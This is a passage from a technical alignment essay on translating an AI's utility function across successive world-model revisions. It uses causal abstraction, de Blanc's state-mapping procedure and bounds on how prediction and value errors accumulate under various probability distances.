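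The remedy is to keep A_1 and link A_3 to it directly. Here the averaging map, τ_31, provides that link, and the utility U∘τ_1∘τ_31 again gives 8 and −2. The AI has to store A_1's equations as well as its utilities, because they are needed to test whether a proposed link preserves A_1's predictions. As a further check, σ∘τ_31 should equal τ_3, as it does here. The remedy may not work, because A_3 might refine A_2 without refining A_1. Until a good link exists, the AI should still use A_1 to evaluate any choice that affects the resident.

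Coarsening can damage predictions as well as values if the merged interventions have different effects, as with total cholesterol, which includes both LDL and HDL. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) extends the existing definitions of causal abstraction to such cases with "projected abstractions". These may repair the coarse model's predictions, but they can't recover a ranking of states that the coarse model no longer distinguishes.

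### Extension

An extension keeps the old variables and adds new ones. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) studies extensions and abstractions together, using causal spaces instead of structural equations. A causal space has a set of variables, a probability distribution P over their joint values, and a rule K_S for each subset S of the variables. Given values for S, K_S returns the distribution over all the variables after someone sets S to those values. If S is empty, the rule returns P. These rules are part of the definition of a causal space, whereas in a structural causal model they follow from the equations.

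A causal transformation from one space to another has two parts. The map ρ assigns each source variable to a target variable, and κ sends each source state to a probability distribution over target states. The pair must meet three conditions:

- The value of a target variable that has sources may depend only on those sources.
- Translating the source distribution P with κ must give the target's P.
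- Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening, at least for the target variables that have sources.

The transformation is an abstraction if every target variable has at least one source. An inclusion runs from a smaller model to a larger one, so some target variables have no source. For these variables, κ draws values from their distribution given the old variables. Buchholz and colleagues prove that this is a valid causal transformation for any acyclic structural causal model, provided the smaller model makes the same predictions as the larger one about the variables they share. The result holds even if the new variables include a hidden common cause of the old ones.

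By their Lemma 6.1, if a transformation from C¹ to C² is an abstraction, then composing it with a transformation from C² to C³ gives a causal transformation from C¹ to C³. The proof moves an intervention on C³ back to C², where it becomes an intervention on some set of variables. It can then move back to C¹ only if all of those variables have sources there, which an abstraction guarantees.

Buchholz and colleagues show with an example that the lemma needs this condition. Let X_1 and X_2 be independent standard normal variables, and let Y = X_1 + X_2 + N, where N is standard normal noise. We can think of X_1 as heat from a radiator, X_2 as heat from sunshine and Y as the temperature of the room, all measured from their averages. The three causal spaces are

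- C¹, with the variables X_1 and Y,
- C², with X_1, X_2 and Y,
- C³, with the total heat X = X_1 + X_2, and Y.

The inclusion from C¹ to C² and the abstraction from C² to C³ are both valid. Given the radiator heat X_1 = x and the temperature Y = y, the inclusion draws the sunshine X_2 from a normal distribution with mean (y − x)/2 and variance 1/2. Adding x gives a total heat with mean (y + x)/2, so the total heat under the composite map depends on the room's temperature. This breaks the first condition, because the only source of X in C¹ is X_1.

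The composite also gives wrong answers about interventions. Suppose the radiator is at x = 0 and the room is at y = 4. Fixing the radiator at 0 before translating redraws the room's temperature with mean 0, and the total heat also has mean 0. Translating first gives the total heat a mean of 2, and holding it at the translated value gives the room a mean temperature of 2. The results differ because the room's old temperature still influences the second.

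This example is an extension followed by a coarsening. If the coarsening comes first, the forward maps do compose, because the first map is an abstraction. But forward maps don't help much with values, since applying a utility defined on the old model to the new one requires a map from new to old. In the example, the map back from C³ would have to recover the radiator's share from the total heat. If people care about the radiator because its heat costs money, C³ leaves out the quantity they care about.

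For a pure extension, the map back drops the new variables, as constructive abstractions allow. Suppose the AI adds a window to A_1. Opening it lowers the temperature by 6 degrees, but nobody opens it unless the AI does. Dropping the window is exact as long as the AI leaves the window alone. If the AI switches the heating on and opens the window, the temperature is 20, 14 or 8 degrees, so the room is warm with probability 0.2. Dropping the window turns this action into "switch the heating on", for which the old model gives a probability of 0.9 that the room is warm. The pulled-back utility still scores the resulting states correctly, so the action's expected utility under the new model is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × (−2) = 0, instead of the 7 that the old model gives. But the pulled-back utility gives no weight to a new variable such as air quality except through its effects on the old ones.

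A new model may also cover only part of the old one, perhaps in more detail. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) call the link between two such models an embedding in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*. In their example, a coarse model of an ecosystem covers hunting, predators, deer and squirrels. One detailed model includes hunting but no predators, while another includes wolves and eagles but no hunting. Neither detailed model determines a full state of the coarse model, so a utility function that depends on both hunting and predators cannot be evaluated in either. Joining the two means looking for a larger model consistent with both, and there may be several.

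### Replacement

Caloric theory treated heat as a fluid that flows between bodies and is never created or destroyed. Kinetic theory treats heat as the motion of particles, which friction can keep producing for as long as work is done. The two theories give similar accounts of a hot body warming a cold one, but different accounts of a drill boring through metal. An AI that moves from caloric to kinetic theory can therefore translate many ordinary statements about heat, but it cannot map the quantity of caloric exactly onto anything in the new theory.

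A replacement may also merge some variables and split others. Buchholz and colleagues doubt that a single framework can handle both at once, because an intervention on an old variable may not correspond to any meaningful intervention on the new ones. Learning just one new effect can also make an old model false. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) describes a coarse model that merges two settings of a variable, where the fine model specifies the effect of only one of them. If the AI then learns that the other setting has a different effect, no coarse model with the same map is an abstraction of the fine one.

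When neither model is an abstraction of the other, a third model may still connect them. Armstrong (2021), in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, considers the ideal gas law and a model of bouncing atoms, which agree only approximately. His models consist of possible worlds with probabilities, and a relation r pairs worlds in one model with worlds in the other. If every world with positive probability has at least one partner with positive probability, there is an underlying model whose worlds are the pairs. When its probabilities are projected onto the old and new models, they differ from the originals by αL(r) and (1 − α)L(r) respectively, where L(r) is the smallest possible total error. The Modeller can set α anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on which model they trust more. Setting α = 0 makes the projection match the old model exactly and puts all the error on the new one, and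 α = 1 does the reverse.

Armstrong suggests using L(r) to measure how severe an ontological crisis is. A low value can mean that the two models nearly agree, or that they disagree only in unlikely situations. The second case is less reassuring for an AI that acts, because its actions may make those situations common.

The underlying model need not be unique either, which makes such links hard to chain. Suppose three successive theories each classify half of all bodies as hot and half as cold. In one underlying model, the old and middle theories agree on 75% of bodies, and in another, the middle and new theories agree on 75%. If the middle theory disagrees with the other two on the same bodies, the old and new theories always agree. If it disagrees with them on entirely different bodies, they agree only half the time. So if human utility is 1 for a body that is hot in the old theory and 0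 for a cold one, the two links show only that the value of "hot" in the new theory is between 0.5 and 1.

Some concepts may carry over more reliably. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee one agent's hidden variables are a function of another's, even when the two agents have different internal models of the same observations. It also proves that the guarantee tolerates small violations of these conditions. Whether a given human concept satisfies them has to be established separately.

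### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc proposed a way to find the maps automatically when the new model does not refine the old one, provided both models are finite-state. At each time step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix T^x gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix B gives the probability of each reading in each state. The agent's possible actions and readings stay the same when it changes models.

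The procedure searches for two matrices of probabilities. One, φ, maps each new state to a distribution over old states. The other, ψ, maps each old state to a distribution over new states. (De Blanc writes ψ as φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.) He wants the maps to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the states' labels, and to be nearly one-to-one if the models are nearly identical.

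Each model should also be able to simulate the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model with φ, apply the old model's T^x, and translate the result back with ψ. This should give roughly what the new T^x gives directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the translated states should predict the same sensor readings. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the procedure minimises

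Σ_x [D(T_1^x ‖ ψT_0^xφ) + D(T_0^x ‖ φT_1^xψ)] + D(B_1 ‖ B_0φ) + D(B_0 ‖ B_1ψ).

D adds up the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences between corresponding columns. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, the divergence is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when p and q are equal. The sensor terms follow de Blanc's verbal description because the matrices in his printed formula are the wrong sizes to multiply. The translated utility is U∘φ, which gives each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

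De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A hill-climbing program started from random matrices found several local optima, and de Blanc reports the best from ten runs. There, φ maps each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, new cell 2 to old cell 2, and new cell 4 to old cell 3, and splits the middle cell almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

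If the agent moves left from the right end, the new model predicts cell 4 with certainty. Going through the old model instead leads to old cell 3, which ψ translates to new cell 4 with probability 0.715. This step adds −log 0.715, or about 0.34, to the total score. Even a perfect refinement would usually score above zero, because ψ can only assign probabilities to details that the old model lacks. Causal abstraction doesn't penalise this, since it only requires translation from fine to coarse.

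The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. If the goal had been old cell 2, the same φ would give a utility of 1 to new cell 2 and 0.503 to the middle cell, which gives the same sensor readings. Translating to the other model and back returns the middle cell to itself only 28% of the time, although de Blanc describes the result as close to the identity.

He calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. It doesn't yet cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or agents whose sensors or motors change, so it doesn't solve his example of the temperature goal and quantum mechanics. He also questions the distinction between uncertainty about which model is right and uncertainty about the state within a model. Alternatively, the agent could have a single model with utilities for only some of its states and would have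 to generalise from those.

De Blanc considers only one change of model. The natural extension to a chain of changes is to write U as a row of utilities and multiply it by each map in turn, which gives Uφ_1φ_2…φ_n. Each utility in a new row is a weighted average of those in the previous row, so the gap in utility between the best and worst states can never grow, and it shrinks whenever φ mixes them.

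His corridor matrices show how quickly this can happen. Suppose the agent wants to be in cell 2 of the four-cell corridor, switches to the five-cell model, and later switches back. The quantity being minimised is symmetric, so the agent can use ψ as the map for switching back. It now has the model it started with, but the utility of cell 2 has fallen from 1 to 0.85, and that of cell 3 has risen from 0 to 0.14. After five round trips the utilities are about 0.57 and 0.40, and after ten they are about 0.47 and 0.45, so the agent barely prefers the cell it originally wanted. If it had wanted to be in the cell at the right end, that cell's utility would have stayed almost unchanged, because the sensors identify the cell at every step.

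Applying the procedure directly to the first and last models would have avoided the problem. They are identical, so the map that sends every state to itself has a score of zero. The product of the maps along the chain scores worse, even though each map was the best found for its own link, because the procedure does not optimise the product. For practical use, De Blanc suggests something closer to the direct approach. Before turning the agent on, programmers would write the utility function on one model they understand and use the procedure to translate it to every other model the agent might adopt.

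## How approximation error adds up along a chain

Exact abstractions are rare. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* points out that any abstraction learned from data is approximate. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, think the same is true of coarse scientific models in general. The ideal gas law, for example, describes real gases only roughly. A chain of ten revisions is therefore likely to contain ten errors, and the total may be too large even if each error is acceptable.

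The limit on the total error depends on the distance used to compare two predictions. With some distances, the total is at most the sum of the links' errors. The KL divergence, which de Blanc used to compare models, gives no such limit. With distances that depend on how different two states are, the maps can magnify errors.

### The error of one link

The abstraction error measures how far a link is from satisfying the consistency equation or, in mathematicians' terms, how far its diagram is from commuting. For an intervention i on A_k, it is

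ε_k(i) = d(P_(k−1)[ω_k(i)], τ_k(P_k[i])),

where d is whichever distance the modeller prefers.

People usually want a single error value for the whole link. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) and *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) both use the largest error over all interventions. Méloux and colleagues prefer the average, which is easier to estimate by sampling. From here on, ε_k without an intervention in brackets stands for the largest error.

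The error also depends on how people carry out a coarse intervention. Rischel and Weichwald require the modeller to specify this with an intervention kernel, which gives the probability of each fine intervention that might implement a given coarse one. If doctors raise total cholesterol only with diets that have similar effects on LDL and HDL, a model that contains only the total will have a small error. If they might prescribe any diet, the error will be larger.

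Kernels can also hide errors. Suppose a coarse model predicts a 50% risk of heart disease for patients whose diet has raised their total cholesterol. One such diet leads to a risk of 20% and another to 80%. If the kernel gives the two diets equal probability, the average risk is 50%, so the error is zero by Rischel and Weichwald's definition, even though the prediction is 30 percentage points off for either diet. Beckers and colleagues also allow a distribution over implementations, but they measure the distance for each one before averaging, which gives an error of 0.3 if the distance between a sick patient and a healthy one is 1. Their approach is safer for an AI that chooses how to implement "make the room warm", since it will probably settle on one method rather than pick at random.

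### Why KL divergences don't add up

Méloux and colleagues mention two research groups that score abstractions by averaging the KL divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), over interventions. However, the divergence across a chain of two links can be large even when the divergence at each link is small.

Rischel and Weichwald show this with a model of a room that has two air conditioners. Each unit has settings from 1 to 100, and the temperature also runs from 1 to 100. In the most detailed model, A_2, the probability of temperature n is proportional to

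- 1/n² if both units are at 100,
- 1/n³ if only the first unit is at 100,
- 1/100ⁿ if the first unit is at any other setting.

If nobody intervenes, every setting of each unit is equally likely. The middle model, A_1, removes the influence of the second unit by averaging over its settings. The last model, A_0, does the same with the first unit, so it predicts the same temperatures whatever anyone does. The maps leave all values unchanged, and the only simplification is deleting arrows from the causal graph.

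Suppose someone sets both units to 100. The KL divergence from A_2 to A_1 is 0.22, and the divergence from A_1 to A_0 is 0.39. These add up to 0.61, but the divergence from A_2 to A_0 is 1.52.

The probability of a temperature above 1 also changes a great deal. It is 39% in A_2, but in A_1 it is 0.01 × 0.388 + 0.99 × 0.168, or about 17%, because the second unit is at 100 only one time in a hundred. In A_0 it is 0.01 × 0.170 + 0.99 × 0.010, or about 1.2%. Rischel and Weichwald give the last figure as 0.01%, perhaps because they wrote a probability of about 0.01 as a percentage. Their divergences, however, follow from the probabilities above.

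The divergences fail to add up because each one weights its errors by a different distribution. For any three distributions P, Q and R,

KL(P, R) = KL(P, Q) + KL(Q, R) + Σ (P − Q) log(Q/R).

The last term is positive if P gives more weight than Q to the outcomes that R underestimates. In the example, A_1 assigns every temperature from 4 upwards about 100 times the probability that A_0 does. These temperatures have a total probability of 3.5% in A_1, so A_0's underestimate adds little to the divergence between those two models. In A_2 their total probability is 17%, so the same underestimate counts almost five times as much.

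Rischel and Weichwald prove that the divergence across a two-link chain can be as large as we like, even when each link's divergence is as small as we like and the distributions are on a finite set. They start with three distributions over the positive integers, proportional to 1/x², 1/x³ and 1/2ˣ. The divergences from the first to the second and from the second to the third are finite. But the divergence from the first to the third includes the sum of (1/x²) × x = 1/x over all integers, which is infinite. Blending the middle distribution into the other two makes both link divergences as small as we like, while the overall divergence stays infinite. Finally, they combine all integers from N upwards into a single outcome, which makes the overall divergence finite, but it grows without limit as N increases.

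The same thing can happen with only two outcomes. Suppose the probability that a pipe bursts is 1 in 100 in A_2, 1 in 10,000 in A_1 and e^(−1000), practically zero, in A_0. The divergence is about 0.04 from A_2 to A_1 and 0.10 from A_1 to A_0, but about 9.9 from A_2 to A_0. The divergence from A_1 to A_0 is small only because a burst was already very unlikely in A_1. If people check each revision only against the previous model, they could lose track of a rare disaster over two steps that both look small.

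### The Jensen–Shannon distance

Rischel and Weichwald use the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. To compare P and Q, toss a fair coin and draw an outcome from P if it lands heads and from Q if it lands tails. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mutual information between the coin and the outcome, or how much the outcome reveals about the coin on average. With M = (P + Q)/2, it equals

½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M).

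The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of this. It is 0 if P and Q are the same and reaches its maximum, 1 with logarithms to base 2, if they have no possible outcome in common. Because M is always at least half of P, the ratio P/M never exceeds 2, so a single outcome with little or no probability under Q can't dominate the sum as it can in the KL divergence.

The distance adds up along a chain because of two properties:

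- It satisfies the triangle inequality, d(P, R) ≤ d(P, Q) + d(Q, R).
- Further processing can't increase it, so d(τ(P), τ(Q)) ≤ d(P, Q) for any map τ. Someone who sees only a translated outcome can't learn more about the coin than someone who sees the original outcome and could translate it themselves.

Take an intervention i on A_2, and let j = ω_2(i) and l = ω_1(j) be its translations at A_1 and A_0. Then

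d(P_0[l], τ_1(τ_2(P_2[i])))

≤ d(P_0[l], τ_1(P_1[j])) + d(τ_1(P_1[j]), τ_1(τ_2(P_2[i])))

≤ d(P_0[l], τ_1(P_1[j])) + d(P_1[j], τ_2(P_2[i]))

≤ ε_1 + ε_2.

The first step is the triangle inequality, and the second removes τ_1 from both arguments of the last distance. Repeating the argument for each further link gives a total error of at most ε_1 + … + ε_n. As with exact transformations, j must be one of the interventions used to check the older link, since otherwise the bound ε_1 doesn't apply to it.

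Rischel and Weichwald's own proof also has to deal with the random choice of implementation. Suppose the kernel picks a fine intervention and an observer sees only the outcome. An observer who also knew which intervention it picked would know at least as much about the coin, but still no more than the most revealing single intervention allows. Mixing interventions therefore can't make the distance larger than the largest distance for any single intervention.

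In the air-conditioner example, using natural logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon distances are 0.20 and 0.22 for the links and 0.37 for the chain, which is below the links' sum of 0.42. This bound requires taking the square root of the divergences. The divergences themselves are 0.04 and 0.05 for the links and 0.14 for the chain, which is above the links' sum of 0.09. For n links that each have a divergence of δ, the argument only limits the total divergence to n²δ. If ten links each have a divergence of 0.01 in base 2, the limit is 1, which is already the maximum possible divergence.

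Even with an additive distance, allowing every link the same error lets the total error grow past any limit as the AI keeps revising its model. Keeping the total under a fixed limit requires smaller allowances for later links. For example, allowing an error of 0.05 for τ_1, 0.025 for τ_2, and half the previous allowance for each further link keeps the total below 0.1 for any number of revisions.

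The abstraction error compares models only with each other, and Rischel and Weichwald point out that a coarse model may be closer to reality than the fine one. They propose a game to measure a model's distance from reality. One player picks an intervention and tosses a coin to decide whether to carry it out in the world or sample a result from the model. The second player sees the intervention and the result, and gives a probability p that the result came from the world. The second player scores 1 + log₂ p if it did and 1 + log₂(1 − p) if it didn't. (The paper prints minus signs instead of plus signs, but that would reward wrong answers.) The best possible average score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model and the world.

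If A_n is within a distance δ of reality, then A_0 should be within δ + ε_1 + … + ε_n of reality, and no further experiments are needed to get this bound. This assumes that people measure the human-level variables by translating measurements of the fine-grained ones, and that they carry out human-level interventions according to the kernels.

### Total variation

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, and it equals ½ Σ |P − Q|. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, and processing can't increase it, so the proof above applies to it as well. The table compares the four measures for the air conditioners.

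| Measure | A_2 to A_1 | A_1 to A_0 | Sum | A_2 to A_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Total variation | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The total variation of the chain equals the sum because both simplifications shift probability in the same direction, towards a temperature of 1. Errors can also cancel. If a room is warm with probability 0.90 in A_2, 0.85 in A_1 and 0.90 in A_0, each link has an error of 0.05 but the chain has none. The sum is therefore only an upper limit on the chain's error, and when people can compare A_n with A_0 directly, they may find a much smaller error.

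KL divergences for the individual links can still give a limit for the whole chain. Méloux and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, which says that the total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For the air conditioners, converting each link's divergence and adding the results gives a limit of 0.33 + 0.44 = 0.77, about twice the true value of 0.38. A chain of ten links, each with a divergence of 0.01, has a total variation of at most 0.71.

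Méloux and colleagues also bound the KL divergence of the chain, provided that the probabilities from the newer link never differ by more than a fixed factor. The extra term is then at most twice the logarithm of that factor, multiplied by the total variation of the older link. This bound can be large compared with the errors themselves. If two links each have a divergence of 0.01 and the factor is 10, the bound is 0.33.

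### Average errors and the choice of tests

So far, ε_k has been the largest error over all interventions. Méloux and colleagues define a Causal Abstraction Error (CAE) that usually averages over randomly chosen tests. Each test applies an intervention to both models and compares the coarse model's output with the translation of the fine model's output. The top-down version draws a coarse intervention and then a compatible fine one. The bottom-up version draws a fine intervention and translates it. If the models are stochastic, each test can compare whole distributions.

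Some of the tests also disturb variables that the map drops, to check that they have no effect. Méloux and colleagues call this a test of faithfulness. In the heated home with a window, the map that drops the window is exact as long as nobody opens the window. Opening it shifts the distribution of temperatures by 0.7 in total variation, whether the heating is on or off. If all the tests switch the heating and half of them also open the window, the average error is 0.35, compared with zero if none of them open it.

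With total variation as the distance, Méloux and colleagues prove that

CAE(A_2 to A_0) ≤ CAE(A_2 to A_1) + CAE(A_1 to A_0),

and that the two sides are equal if the newer link has no error. The proof applies the triangle inequality and the processing property to each test and then takes averages.

The proof requires the tests to match across levels. For the bottom-up version, the older link must be tested on the mix of interventions produced by translating the newer link's tests. For the top-down version, translating random human-level interventions downward must produce the mix of tests used at each level. Drawing a fine intervention by way of A_1 must also give the same probabilities as drawing it directly from the human-level one. Méloux and colleagues note that these conditions hold if every test is equally likely and each coarse state corresponds to the same number of fine states.

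Even the heated home doesn't meet the condition about equal numbers of states. Suppose people test each of the three zones at 10, 20 or 30 degrees, with all 27 combinations equally likely. Seven combinations average 20 degrees, but only one averages 10. To match these tests in the bottom-up version, they would have to test the older link at 20 degrees seven times as often as at 10.

If the tests don't match, the limit can fail badly. Suppose that at exactly 18 degrees, the lowest temperature that τ_1 counts as warm, the resident in A_1 is comfortable only half the time. In A_0 the resident of a warm room is always comfortable, so the error at 18 degrees is 0.5. People test the older link on 100 temperatures, including 18, and find no error at any of the others, so the average error is 0.005. The newer link is exact, so the two averages also add up to 0.005.

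But an AI might always hold the zones' average temperature at 18 degrees because that warms the room with the least energy. All of its interventions then translate to the one bad test, and the chain's average error is 0.5. In general, if no intervention is more than c times as common in use as in testing, the older link's average error in use is at most c times its average error in testing. In this example c is 100, and 100 × 0.005 = 0.5.

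The average error is a weak guarantee for an AI that searches for the best action, because the search may repeatedly lead it to the same unusual intervention. The largest error gives a safer limit because it doesn't depend on how often each intervention is used, although people can only estimate it for the interventions they test.

### Distances that the maps can stretch

Total variation and the Jensen–Shannon distance do not account for how different two states are. If A_1 predicts exactly 20 degrees and the zones in A_2 average exactly 20.1, both distances are at their maximum, just as they would be if the zones averaged 8.

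Beckers and colleagues avoid this by starting with a metric on the states of the coarse model, such as the difference in degrees. For each intervention, they compare the state the coarse model predicts with the translation of the state the fine model predicts, given the same outside influences. They average this distance over the outside influences, then take the largest of these averages across all interventions. If the outside influences in the two models can be matched in several ways, they use the match that gives the smallest error. If the result is at most α, the coarse model is an approximate abstraction with error α.

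Beckers and colleagues also define a version that measures the probability that the error is at least β, for people who care mainly about serious mistakes.

Rischel and Weichwald object that this approach requires the modeller to decide how much a coarse variable matters when they may have only just invented that variable. If people know what they will use the model for, they could instead judge it by the actions they would choose based on it. The objection is weaker for A_0, since people already know which differences in the human model matter to them. It is stronger for the intermediate models, whose variables people may barely understand.

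In Rischel and Weichwald's framework, using a metric like this amounts to replacing the Jensen–Shannon distance with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The Wasserstein distance satisfies the triangle inequality, but applying the same map to both distributions can increase it. If a map sends two states that are 1 unit apart to states that are 2 units apart, the distance between the corresponding distributions can double.

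Let L_j be the most that τ_j can stretch a distance, so that two states of A_j at distance x always map to states of A_(j−1) at distance L_j·x or less. The proof for the Jensen–Shannon distance still works if removing τ_1 costs a factor of L_1. For two links, the total is at most ε_1 + L_1ε_2. The error of a third link has to pass through both τ_2 and τ_1, which adds L_1L_2ε_3. For a chain of n links, the error is at most

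Σ ε_k·L_1·L_2·…·L_(k−1), with the sum running from k = 1 to n.

If every link has an error of 0.01 and no map stretches distances, the total error after ten revisions is at most 0.10. If every map can stretch distances by up to a factor of 1.5, the limit rises to 0.01 × (1.5¹⁰ − 1)/0.5, or about 1.13. The oldest link contributes 0.01 to this limit, but the newest contributes 0.38 because its error passes through nine maps. After twenty revisions the limit is about 66. If two human-level states can be at most 1 apart, even the limit of 1.13 gives no information.

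Changing units doesn't reduce the sum. Doubling all distances in A_1 halves L_1 but doubles both ε_2 and L_2, so each term stays the same. A modeller could choose units in which no map stretches distances, but the errors of the later links would be larger in those units.

Maps with thresholds stretch distances the most. Suppose A_1 predicts 18.0 degrees after an intervention, while the zones in A_2 average 17.9. The newer link is only 0.1 degrees off, but τ_1 sends 18.0 to "warm" and 17.9 to "cold". If these labels are 1 unit apart, L_1 is at least 10, and no finite L_1 is large enough if temperatures can be arbitrarily close to 18. Averaging does not increase the largest error, so if no zone is off by more than half a degree, neither is the average.

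Beckers and colleagues replace L with a factor k that is often smaller, because k is calculated only from the pairs of states that the two models predict for the same intervention and outside influences. If interventions in the heated home set only the heating, the temperature is always 8, 14, 20 or 26 degrees. The closest values on opposite sides of the threshold are 6 degrees apart, so k is at most 1/6 for the room variable. But k depends on the models and the interventions, so it would have to be recalculated for every revision. It would increase sharply if the AI began to hold rooms near 18 degrees.

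Each time the AI revises its model, people can avoid the factors by translating both sides of the new comparison all the way to A_0 and measuring the distance there. The triangle inequality alone then guarantees that the total error is at most the sum of these distances, whatever the metric. Since 20 and 20.1 degrees are both warm, the difference between them no longer counts, while the difference between 17.9 and 18.0 counts in full. The bound covers only the distinctions that A_0 makes, but the pulled-back utility depends only on those.

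### Splitting an approximate abstraction

An approximate abstraction can come from two separate steps, one exact abstraction and one approximation. Beckers and colleagues call one model an approximation of another if they have the same variables and differ only in their equations. They show that the order of the steps affects the error:

- If the exact abstraction comes first and someone then approximates the coarse model with an error of α, the total error is α.
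- If someone approximates the fine model first, with an error of α, and then abstracts exactly, the total error can be as large as kα, because the map acts on the approximation error.

In the heated home, rounding a probability in A_0 affects only that probability. Whether a small error in A_1's temperatures matters depends on how close they are to 18 degrees.

Beckers and colleagues prove that some approximate abstractions don't split into two such steps. In one counterexample, the fine model has three binary variables, A, B and C, which are all 0 unless someone intervenes. The coarse model records whether A differs from B and whether B differs from C, and it predicts that neither pair ever differs. The allowed interventions set A or B, and all of them translate to doing nothing in the coarse model.

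Setting B to 1 makes B differ from both other variables, so the coarse model is wrong. Making the coarse model exact without changing it would require rewriting the fine equations so that setting A makes B copy A, and setting B makes A copy B. Each variable would then cause the other, which their models don't allow.

A constructive map, in which each coarse variable summarises its own block of fine variables, avoids this problem. Beckers and colleagues prove that with such a map, we can always first approximate the fine model by changing its equations but not its variables, so that the coarse model is an exact abstraction of the result. An algorithm can find the new equations in time polynomial in the number of interventions multiplied by the number of settings of the outside influences. For other maps, they show that deciding whether such a model exists is in NP, which means that a computer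 can check a proposed solution quickly but may not be able to find one quickly.

Abstracting first and approximating afterwards may be impossible even for a constructive map, because there may be no exact abstraction to approximate. Suppose a boiler heats a pipe, the pipe heats a radiator, and a coarse model combines the boiler and radiator into one variable but keeps the pipe separate. Setting the boiler and radiator changes the pipe, so the combined variable must affect the pipe. But setting the pipe changes the radiator, so the pipe must also affect the combined variable. No coarse model without a causal loop can get both effects exactly right.

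For a chain of constructive maps between finite, deterministic models, the theorem lets us move all the errors to the newest model. The first step replaces A_1's equations so that A_0 is an exact abstraction of the altered A_1. The next step replaces A_2's equations so that the altered A_1 is an exact abstraction of the altered A_2, and so on up to A_n. If neighbouring links use the same interventions, the human model is then an exact abstraction of the altered A_n. Comparing the original A_n with the altered one would show where the AI's latest beliefs differ from a world in which the human model is exactly right.

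The theorem doesn't limit how far apart the two versions of A_n may be, though. The error α measures distances between coarse states, and the corresponding fine states could be much further apart.

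## From errors in prediction to errors in value

A prediction error affects a chain of values only if it changes how good an action seems. For an intervention i on the newest model A_n, let V_n(i) be the expected pulled-back utility according to A_n. Let V_0(i) be the expected human utility according to A_0, after the intervention maps have translated i into an intervention on A_0. The two are equal if every map is exact.

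If they differ, the difference matters to anyone who relies on A_0, such as people who approve the AI's plans by working out the effects in human terms. An AI that plans entirely in A_n and scores the resulting states with U_n doesn't use A_0's predictions, but its choices may then look wrong to the people checking them.

### The error in expected utility

Suppose the human utility U always lies between 0 and B. Let Q be the distribution over human-level states that A_0 predicts, and let P be the translation of what A_n predicts. Then

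V_n(i) − V_0(i) = Σ_a (P(a) − Q(a)) × U(a).

If the total variation distance between P and Q is d, the states that P makes more likely gain a total probability of d. Each is worth at most B, so together they add at most B·d. The other states add nothing or subtract something, because U is never negative. The same argument with P and Q swapped gives the limit in the other direction. Since the total variation of a chain is at most the sum of its links' errors,

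|V_n(i) − V_0(i)| ≤ B·(ε_1 + … + ε_n).

If the lowest utility isn't 0, B is the difference between the highest and the lowest. In the heated home, utilities run from −2 to 10, so B is 12 and a total error of 0.05 changes an expected utility by at most 0.6 points.

No smaller limit would work for every utility function, because the error is exactly B·d when U is B wherever P exceeds Q and 0 everywhere else. For a single fixed utility function, measuring each link's error in expected utility can give a smaller limit. These errors also add up along the chain, and they leave out mistakes about things that don't affect U, but changing U would mean measuring them again.

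Zennaro and colleagues prove a similar bound for decision problems in which each model has its own rewards. Their bound has a second term, the reward discrepancy, which measures how much translation alone shifts the rewards. This term is zero by definition for a pulled-back utility.

If people measure errors with the Jensen–Shannon distance, they first have to convert them. Sason (2014), in *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures*, gives the smallest Jensen–Shannon divergence that two distributions can have if their total variation is d. In bits, it is at least d²/(2 ln 2). Taking square roots gives

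total variation ≤ √(2 ln 2) × Jensen–Shannon distance ≈ 1.18 × Jensen–Shannon distance.

For small errors, this limit can hardly be improved, since two distributions on two outcomes can come very close to it. Other distributions may be well below it. For example, the distance across the air-conditioner chain is about 0.45 in bits (0.37 with natural logarithms), which limits the total variation to at most 0.53, while the actual total variation is 0.38.

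### The cost of a wrong choice

Let S be the sum ε_1 + … + ε_n. Suppose i is the best option according to A_n, while j looks best in A_0. By A_n's standards, choosing j loses

V_n(i) − V_n(j) = [V_n(i) − V_0(i)] + [V_0(i) − V_0(j)] + [V_0(j) − V_n(j)].

The first and last brackets are each at most B·S. The middle one is zero or negative because j looks at least as good as i in A_0, so the loss is at most 2B·S. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the same argument for an agent that learns the best policy for an approximate model and then follows it in the real environment.

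The factor of two is there because the model can underrate the best option and overrate another. Suppose B is 1, S is 0.1, and A_n values two options at 0.6 and 0.4. A_0 could then value both at 0.5, and someone choosing by A_0 might pick the worse one and lose 0.2.

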